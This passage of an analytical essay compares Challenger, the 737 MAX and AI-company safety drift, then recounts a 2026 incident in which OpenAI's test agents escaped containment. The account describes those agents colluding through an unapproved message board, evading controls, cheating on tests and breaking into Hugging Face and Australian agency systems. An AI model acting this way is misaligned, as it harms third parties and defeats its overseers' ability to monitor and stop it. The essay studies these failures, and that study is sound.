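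In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it before each of the next six launches, and his superiors apparently never knew it existed. In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. One of them, Brian Russell, told the Commission that he had written the request "because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's last launch, NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

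Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Twenty-four safe flights are only weak evidence of safety. If the boosters had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be a 38% chance of getting through 24 flights without a disaster. The damaged rings were much stronger evidence that the boosters were unsafe.

### The night before the launch

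The forecast for the launch was unusually cold. The coldest flight until then had been in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F, and its rings had been among the worst damaged. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal around it moved. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In July 1985 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice-president in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew.

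According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall officials on the evening of 27 January that the cold could freeze the rubber and cause a disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern with temperature. The pattern became clear when the Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four of the coldest is about one in 300.

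Vaughan believed the managers were competent people who followed procedure and sincerely thought the launch was safe. The written reasons for each approval support her. The Commission judged the managers more harshly because they had kept bad news from their superiors. An 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's top-level review, and the chart did not mention the cold.

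NASA redesigned the joint and flew again in September 1988. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank punched a hole in the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and despite the loss of Challenger, managers had again grown used to a warning sign and treated it as a maintenance problem.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, rather than develop a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled in certain conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

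The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes Boeing's financial incentive to make the aircraft seem familiar. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required 737 pilots to train in a simulator for the new model. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

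In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed to move the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down. It did not reanalyse what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and in 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set it off. The chief project engineer who approved the 2016 change told the committee that he had not known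 about the simulator test, that MCAS relied on a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain of that flight did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know how the problem had been solved.

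The FAA then reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA's analysis suggested that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, and 157 people died. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the search for the Lion Air victims.

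Some of the people checking the aircraft for the FAA were Boeing employees, as the law allowed. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered reported "undue pressure". At least four of the employees who did checks for the FAA knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any had told the agency. The FAA's managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists. At least 18 officials had objected to the way the MAX's rudder cables ran through an area that a bursting engine could damage, but the agency certified the aircraft anyway.

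### How quickly the aircraft came back

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months from 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Gol, a Brazilian airline, was the first to resume passenger flights, in December 2020, and American Airlines followed later that month. Europe approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights with it in January 2023.

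Airlines regained confidence almost at once. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAX aircraft in December 2020, and United ordered 200 the following June. The pandemic had emptied most flights, so it is harder to say when passengers regained confidence, but no lasting boycott appeared. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in mid-air. Nobody was killed, and the FAA grounded that version of the aircraft for about three weeks. Americans still flew in record numbers that year.

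The two MAX crashes therefore resemble the Cruise crash more than the Hindenburg. They cost Boeing more than $20 billion and led Congress to tighten the rules on delegation in December 2020, but they did not turn people against flying. Most passengers do not choose a flight by the type of aircraft. Airlines had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which had already sold several years' worth of planes.

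The MAX is a less clear case of normalized deviance than Challenger, because Boeing did not see MCAS go wrong on flight after flight and gradually get used to it. Much of what the committee describes looks more like concealment. By August 2017, for example, Boeing knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. The FAA is a better example of drift, since over decades of mostly safe flying it had let trust in Boeing replace its own checks.

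### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same kind of drift. They compare Challenger, the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island and identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, safety information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and weakening outside oversight. They say a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the drift happens inside those processes. NASA's readiness reviews are an example of this.

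Their evidence of production pressure is the race among a handful of leading companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. The pressure itself is largely undisputed, but they also say that it has reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who urges caution must show that a release is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the launch. For this they cite four general works on AI competition. Three of these were published before 2019, too early to describe today's companies, so this part of the argument is closer to a prediction than a finding.

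False assurance is the closest parallel to the O-rings. AI companies test models on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and treat good scores and trouble-free releases as evidence that both the models and the tests are sound. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. But past success is weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, which flew with much the same joints every time, because a new AI model can do things that the last one could not. Barkett and colleagues cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

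For the third mechanism, they rely mostly on testimony from people who resigned. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also left OpenAI and made similar complaints. Their testimony is valuable, but it does not show that information failed to reach the company's leaders. Leike was an executive, and the leaders presumably knew what he thought and disagreed. If OpenAI ignored warnings in connection with the Hugging Face incident, as reported, then it must have received them. These cases are better evidence of production pressure.

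Barkett and colleagues think weak oversight may be the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. In one way this is worse than the arrangement at Boeing, where employees at least applied the government's rules. However, the evidence does not show that outside oversight of AI companies is getting weaker. There was hardly any to begin with, and California and the European Union have been adding rules for AI since 2024.

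They also claim that AI companies are worse off than their predecessors because the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the historical cases and now appear together. In fact, NASA and Boeing each had several at once. NASA had a slipping schedule, too much faith in past flights and reviews that lost information before it reached senior managers. Boeing had commercial pressure, an uninformed chief engineer and a regulator that relied on the company's own staff.

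Kroll and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis from a wider range of failures, including some in finance and software. An internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of its investments, and collapsed about two and a half years later when rates rose. At Facebook, the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". In AI companies, they see safety reviewers who cannot veto a release, and developers who treat a model's benchmark scores as proof that a whole system is safe. They also describe how the person closest to an accident tends to get the blame. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide, despite the company's own failings.

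The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because both draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They also disagree about which risks to worry about. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from future AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in particular systems now. But their argument about organisations does not depend on that view, because a company that suppresses bad news about a biased medical program could also suppress the news that an agent had escaped from its test environment.

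### What three disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and investigators did that because people had died. Such cases can show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often. Imagine 1,000 organisations, ten of which have a disaster, and suppose that nine of those ten had drifted beforehand. The danger of drifting depends on the other 990:

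| Drifted among the 990 with no disaster | Risk of disaster after drifting | Risk without drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (10%) | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 792 (80%) | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The numbers are invented, but someone who studied only the ten disasters would see the same thing in both rows. They could not tell whether drift is an urgent warning, as in the first row, or mostly a normal part of work, as in the second.

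The paper's evidence fits the second row at least as well as the first. It cites a review of 33 studies, which found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign that drift is built into organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure. But if drift is that common and disasters are rare, most organisations that drift must avoid one, at least for a long time. The warning signs before Challenger also did not stand out at the time. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that people had thought the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

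The paper concedes that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. It argues that outsiders can see the full record of drift only after a disaster, because organisations that have not failed keep their files closed. The paper also admits that people in AI talk about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did. It responds that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same, but acknowledges that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia disaster gives this claim some support, since it happened even though NASA knew all about Challenger.

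To test the argument properly, researchers would need records from organisations that faced the same pressures and did not fail, ideally collected before anyone knew the outcome. They would count how often staff raised a safety objection, how often managers overruled it, and what happened next. The closest comparison may be the US Navy's submarines. The Navy lost 16 outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last loss, it created SUBSAFE, a programme under which no submarine may dive without documented proof that its hull and critical systems are sound. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968. Kroll and colleagues point out that the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so the connection is suggestive at best. But the Navy was under heavy pressure throughout the Cold War, and its record suggests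 that an organisation can resist drift for decades if the people who want to go ahead always have to prove that it is safe.

Large technology companies have managed something similar with outages. In site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much downtime it will accept. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. If it uses up that allowance, the team stops launching new features, and an executive who wants to override the rule has to justify doing so. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves before they are under pressure, so engineers don't have to win the same argument each time. But outages are frequent, easy to measure and bad for business. An AI company cannot set a monthly allowance for catastrophes, though it could set one for smaller events, such as agents getting past their restrictions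 in tests.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could carry out now, using the safety policies that AI companies publish and regularly revise. If companies are learning, the revisions should follow new safety findings and make thresholds more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitors' releases and make the language more permissive. OpenAI's policy already has a clause that looks like drift. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

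The test would still be hard to interpret. There are only a few companies with a few revisions each, and a competitor's powerful new model is both a commercial threat and new information about safety. The published wording may also bear little relation to what happens inside the companies. NASA's rules required a working backup seal from 1977 until the day Challenger was lost, so someone reading only the rules would have found no drift.

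## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI took more than a week to notice, and its investigators later found that agents had been bypassing its controls since May. The break-in seems to have done little lasting damage, but it showed that an AI accident could affect organizations well beyond the company responsible for it.

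Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. The main account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the signs OpenAI missed in May and June and the alert that finally made it act. The company at fault therefore limited the scope of the analysis, whereas the NTSB decided for itself what to investigate after the crash in Tempe.

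### From the first note to the admission

The models were working as agents, each on its own task. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents. On 12 May, during training, an agent missing a file it needed left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the system became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access at about that time.

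On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the shared system while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to the test, saw that agents were using the system as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

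The agents used the system so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders found on 5 July that an intruder had administrator control, took the system offline and cancelled the agents' access. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Two groups of staff had already seen the message board.

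Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Some of them searched other companies' computers for the answers to their test, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

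On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, and staff began to stop the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI admitted this publicly on 21 July, although no law required it to.

| From | To | Days |
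|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 60 |
| OpenAI team notices internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI begins to stop the tests, 19 July | 54 |
| Staff advise against stopping the test, 27 June | Break-in, 11 July | 14 |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 1 |
| Break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face announces it, 16 July | 5 |
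| Break-in, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Public admission, 21 July | 2 |

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. For eight of the ten days that Tom's Hardware criticised it for taking to tell Hugging Face (nine by the dates in the technical report), OpenAI did not know. The more serious delay was in May and June, when staff could see what the agents were doing but nobody with the authority to stop them treated it as dangerous. In July the company repaired the system without asking why its models kept attacking it, and the models found another way out within a day.

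OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face, which already had traces of an OpenAI system in its evidence and would probably have worked out the connection eventually.

OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from these agents' behaviour. It also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June.

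### What the agents damaged

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They collected passwords and keys for other parts of the company's systems, including its internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and put part of it in public datasets. One agent altered a private repository and proposed the change for approval, but Hugging Face never put it into use. On 27 July, Hugging Face expanded its first account to include findings about customers' content, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

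At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster as well as the shared system. Staff had to rebuild the cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

The agents gained nothing from this effort. Most of those involved had already got the answer they needed by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found it. But they had read about the test online and concluded that it would, so they kept looking for a proper solution on Hugging Face.

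Very hard tasks contributed heavily to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and had sometimes rewarded agents that cheated during training. It had not given the model enough reason to stop when a task could not be done honestly.

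### The other organisations affected

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, plus "a few accounts" in other tests. The number grew as OpenAI searched its older records, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The search covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

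Not all of the hundred notices were for confirmed break-ins. OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the information an agent saw was public, and some cases involve what it calls "agent spam", in which agents post messages on other people's websites. In September, researchers found OpenAI agents using a German programming wiki to exchange information. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. More seriously, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents had sent training and test data to outside services (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

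In June, OpenAI agents accessed the websites of four Australian government agencies without permission (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). One agent's task was to find government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a Medicare statistics service, took internal files and login details, and left files of its own. OpenAI says the agents took no records of individual patients or crimes from any of the agencies.

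OpenAI found this activity in mid-August but did not tell the first two agencies until 10 September, and told the last on 24 September. The Australian government therefore learned of the intrusions at least ten weeks after they happened and nearly four weeks after OpenAI knew. That is much longer than the two days between the alert and the admission in July. OpenAI has apologised and promised a taskforce of local experts.

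Other companies had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, after being told they were in a simulation. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

### Warnings from employees

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives said the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

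Large companies receive many warnings, and a journalist who starts from a disaster will usually find someone who predicted it. The executives may have received dozens of similar emails about problems that never led to harm. But this warning was specific and right about the missing safeguard. OpenAI's own investigation found its monitoring software was not running on the tests in which the agents escaped. The reporters also saw the messages, so the case doesn't depend only on people's memories.

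In the autumn OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had worked on the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three former employees answered the allegations about their dismissal in a public letter, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The firings could discourage other employees from reporting bad news, especially while the reasons remain in dispute, though they don't prove that OpenAI was punishing people for doing so.

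### Why people called it a warning shot

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". It saw the incident as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could now get round technical controls, work together through unapproved channels, and do dangerous things that no person had directed. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Booth that if OpenAI could not contain a model at this level, people should worry about much more powerful ones.

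The incident fits the usual meaning of a warning shot, since both companies recovered and a larger accident of the same kind is easy to imagine. It was also an AI accident rather than misuse, because no person wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it was a loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI was able to stop the tests within hours once it decided to, and it had passed up a chance to stop them on 27 June. For most of the time, the company had lost track of its agents but could still have switched them off. That is only slightly reassuring, because an operator can't respond to an accident it doesn't know about.

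Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island fits the way the accident developed well. In both accidents, several small faults combined, and staff fixed what they could see without understanding the rest. Both also had a precursor, which for Three Mile Island was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and for OpenAI was in its own research systems, where staff had two weeks to learn from it. Both accidents could have been far worse, but did little harm to anyone outside.

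But the harm was small for different reasons. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held. OpenAI's containment failed completely, and the harm stayed small mainly because the agents were after the answers to a test and had no reason to destroy anything. If their task had given them a reason to delete data or shut down a service, nothing OpenAI had running would reliably have stopped them in time. In this respect the incident was more alarming than Three Mile Island, although it did far less damage to the company's equipment and frightened far fewer people.

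### Three sceptical readings

**An ordinary security failure** Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that closed test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because it was connected to another service. Khlaaf has audited systems used in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect the most important computers from the internet. Others object to the word "rogue" because it shifts attention from the company to its software. One critic told The National (2026) that she would have expected someone to go to prison. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the agents did what OpenAI had programmed them to do and that its management should leave.

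OpenAI was responsible for the incident. It built the environment, switched off the usual safeguards, left the tests unmonitored and restarted them after an intrusion. But these failures do not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of them recognised that they were doing wrong. One agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and it held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. Others refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but many went ahead.

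Marcus is partly right as well. Nobody wrote a program telling the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating of a similar sort, and the behaviour became more common as training went on. Bad training and bad security are both the company's fault, but they need different remedies. A company that only improved its security would still have models that tried to get past it.

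Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects several attempts to play the event down, including the argument that the test itself explains the behaviour because OpenAI had asked the models to hack with the guardrails off. The best answer to that argument is the Medicare case, in which the agent was looking up a statistic about skin medicines. But that agent also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, which may matter a great deal. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the production version of its software could cut attacks on outside systems during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. If that result holds outside the experiments, people using ChatGPT faced a much smaller risk than these tests might suggest.

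OpenAI's admission was probably not a publicity stunt. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how it divided people, some of whom thought the company was showing off how powerful its models were. The break-in was real, since Hugging Face had announced it and reported it to the police before anyone connected it with OpenAI. A company looking for good publicity would also be unlikely to stage a crime, shut down its own research and then apologise to a foreign government.

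A weaker version of the charge is more plausible: the accident was genuine, but OpenAI described it in a way that flattered its product. In its first statement, OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and invited security teams to apply for access to those models.

The incident is easy to exaggerate. The agents called themselves a "swarm" but got in each other's way. One complained that another's traffic was blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. They misread the test and gained nothing by the attack. Their motive was also familiar, since AI models had been cheating on tests for years. Still, in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters, using previously unknown weaknesses. A human team that did this would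 count as highly skilled, even if it was poorly coordinated.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. In August it paused part of the training of its next flagship, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and it has separated its research systems more strictly from the internet. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to pause the test if they had rated the alert as severe.

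The safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, less than four weeks after publishing them, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now trains these models without live internet access. More hopefully, OpenAI treated the much smaller September escape as a reason to stop, which it had not done in May or June.

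The incident was only one cause of the pauses. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to what Astra could do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI might have paused in August even if the agents had never found Hugging Face. The requirement for monitoring during tests is much easier to trace to the incident, because the agents had exposed the lack of it.

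OpenAI's existing policy provides for a halt in development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk before suitable safeguards exist. In July, Platformer asked the company whether the model that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level, and got no reply. If a break-in like this did not clearly trigger the policy, the threshold may be too high or too vague to be very useful.

The rest of the industry quickly organised to support open models rather than to restrain AI. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to analyse the attack for Hugging Face because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia and dozens of other companies had formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for defence. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of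 the same companies signed a letter urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. Many safety advocates drew the opposite lesson, because open models may soon be able to do what OpenAI's did, and no company can recall them. In Birkland's terms, the organised group readiest to use the incident wanted to keep open models legal.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure, and Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). An Australian parliamentary committee arranged to question an OpenAI executive.

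### Did the public change its mind?

Americans were already wary of AI before July 2026. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked people for several years whether they are more excited or more concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, or equally both.

| Survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
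| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Concern rose 14 points between the second and third surveys, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, without a focusing event such as a large accident. Concern about self-driving cars also rose sharply in 2023 without one.

Most Americans also wanted rules for AI before anything had gone badly wrong. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. An accident could not have increased that majority much, though it might have made people care more about the issue when they voted.

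Other polls show that Americans' opinion of AI was getting worse before the incident. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

The share of people who expect more harm than good rose 11 points in 11 months, or one point a month. At that rate, it would reach about 63% by November 2026 even without the incident. A rise from March to 63% in November would therefore not be evidence that the incident had changed people's minds. The figure would have to be well above 63% to suggest an effect, because two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points through chance alone.

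It is unclear how much public concern about AI has risen since July, and even a large rise could have several causes. People were also worried about their jobs and about electricity bills, which many blamed on data centres. Candidates in November's midterm elections campaigned on both issues, and on children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

The incident was also unlikely to change public opinion suddenly. The news came out gradually, from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July to the notices sent to more than 100 organisations in September. There was nothing to film, and nobody outside the two companies had to leave home or go without electricity.

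Pollsters could separate the causes better by asking about specific fears. If the incident affected opinion, worry that AI systems will escape human control should have risen faster after 21 July than worry about jobs. Comparing people who had heard of the incident with people who had not would be less reliable, since those who follow AI news closely probably already held different opinions.

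## Where the industrial comparisons fail

Many others besides Hinton have compared AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles and policy reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She included only works that engaged with a real nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. This rule may have excluded authors who studied the nuclear record and found nothing useful in it, so the review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how often it helps.

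Most of the 43 works are about the bomb and the states that competed over it. Only the works on domestic safety rules, a relatively new group, deal with the kind of accident Hinton and Wooldridge have in mind.

Hatz found three main uses for the nuclear comparison. First, it provides concepts that can be adapted to AI. Some researchers turned Mutual Assured Destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter any of them from seizing a decisive lead in AI. Second, it provides warnings. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it looked like a way to preserve America's lead, and a treaty on AI could fail for the same reason. Third, it makes bold ideas more credible, since governments once seriously discussed giving an international body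 a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

Hatz considers the comparison clearly valuable because none of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. That is a fair defence, but it sets a low standard, since almost any history can supply concepts and warnings. The comparison can predict how an AI accident would unfold only if AI and reactors are alike in the ways that matter for accidents.

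The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect no race in civilian AI either, because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. This was never quite true of reactors, since fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986. It is even less true of AI agents, since OpenAI's agents got into the websites of four Australian government agencies.

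### Many copies of one model

A reactor is one machine in one place, while thousands of companies may run copies of the same AI model. Suppose 100 reactors each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, for unrelated reasons. On average, one fails each year, and the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about one in 300. Now suppose 100 copies of a model share a flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year of conditions that trigger it in every copy. The average is still one failure a year, but all 100 copies fail together about once a century and none fail in other years, so the people using them would have no smaller failures to learn from beforehand.

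Ordinary software can already fail in many places at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Nuclear reactors can share faults too. After engineers found cracks in the pipes of a French reactor in late 2021, the operator kept about a dozen reactors offline to inspect or repair them. This helped make France a net importer of electricity in 2022 for the first time in more than 40 years. But the cracks grew slowly, and engineers found them before any pipe broke, whereas a software flaw can cause damage within minutes everywhere the software runs.

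Companies can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small share of customers first. This catches faults that appear immediately, but not those that appear only under rare conditions. They can also use models from different developers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare dependence on a single model to dependence on Windows in the 2000s, when malicious programs called worms spread because so many people used the same system. They conclude that governments should not confine powerful AI to a few companies.

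### Models that nobody fully understands

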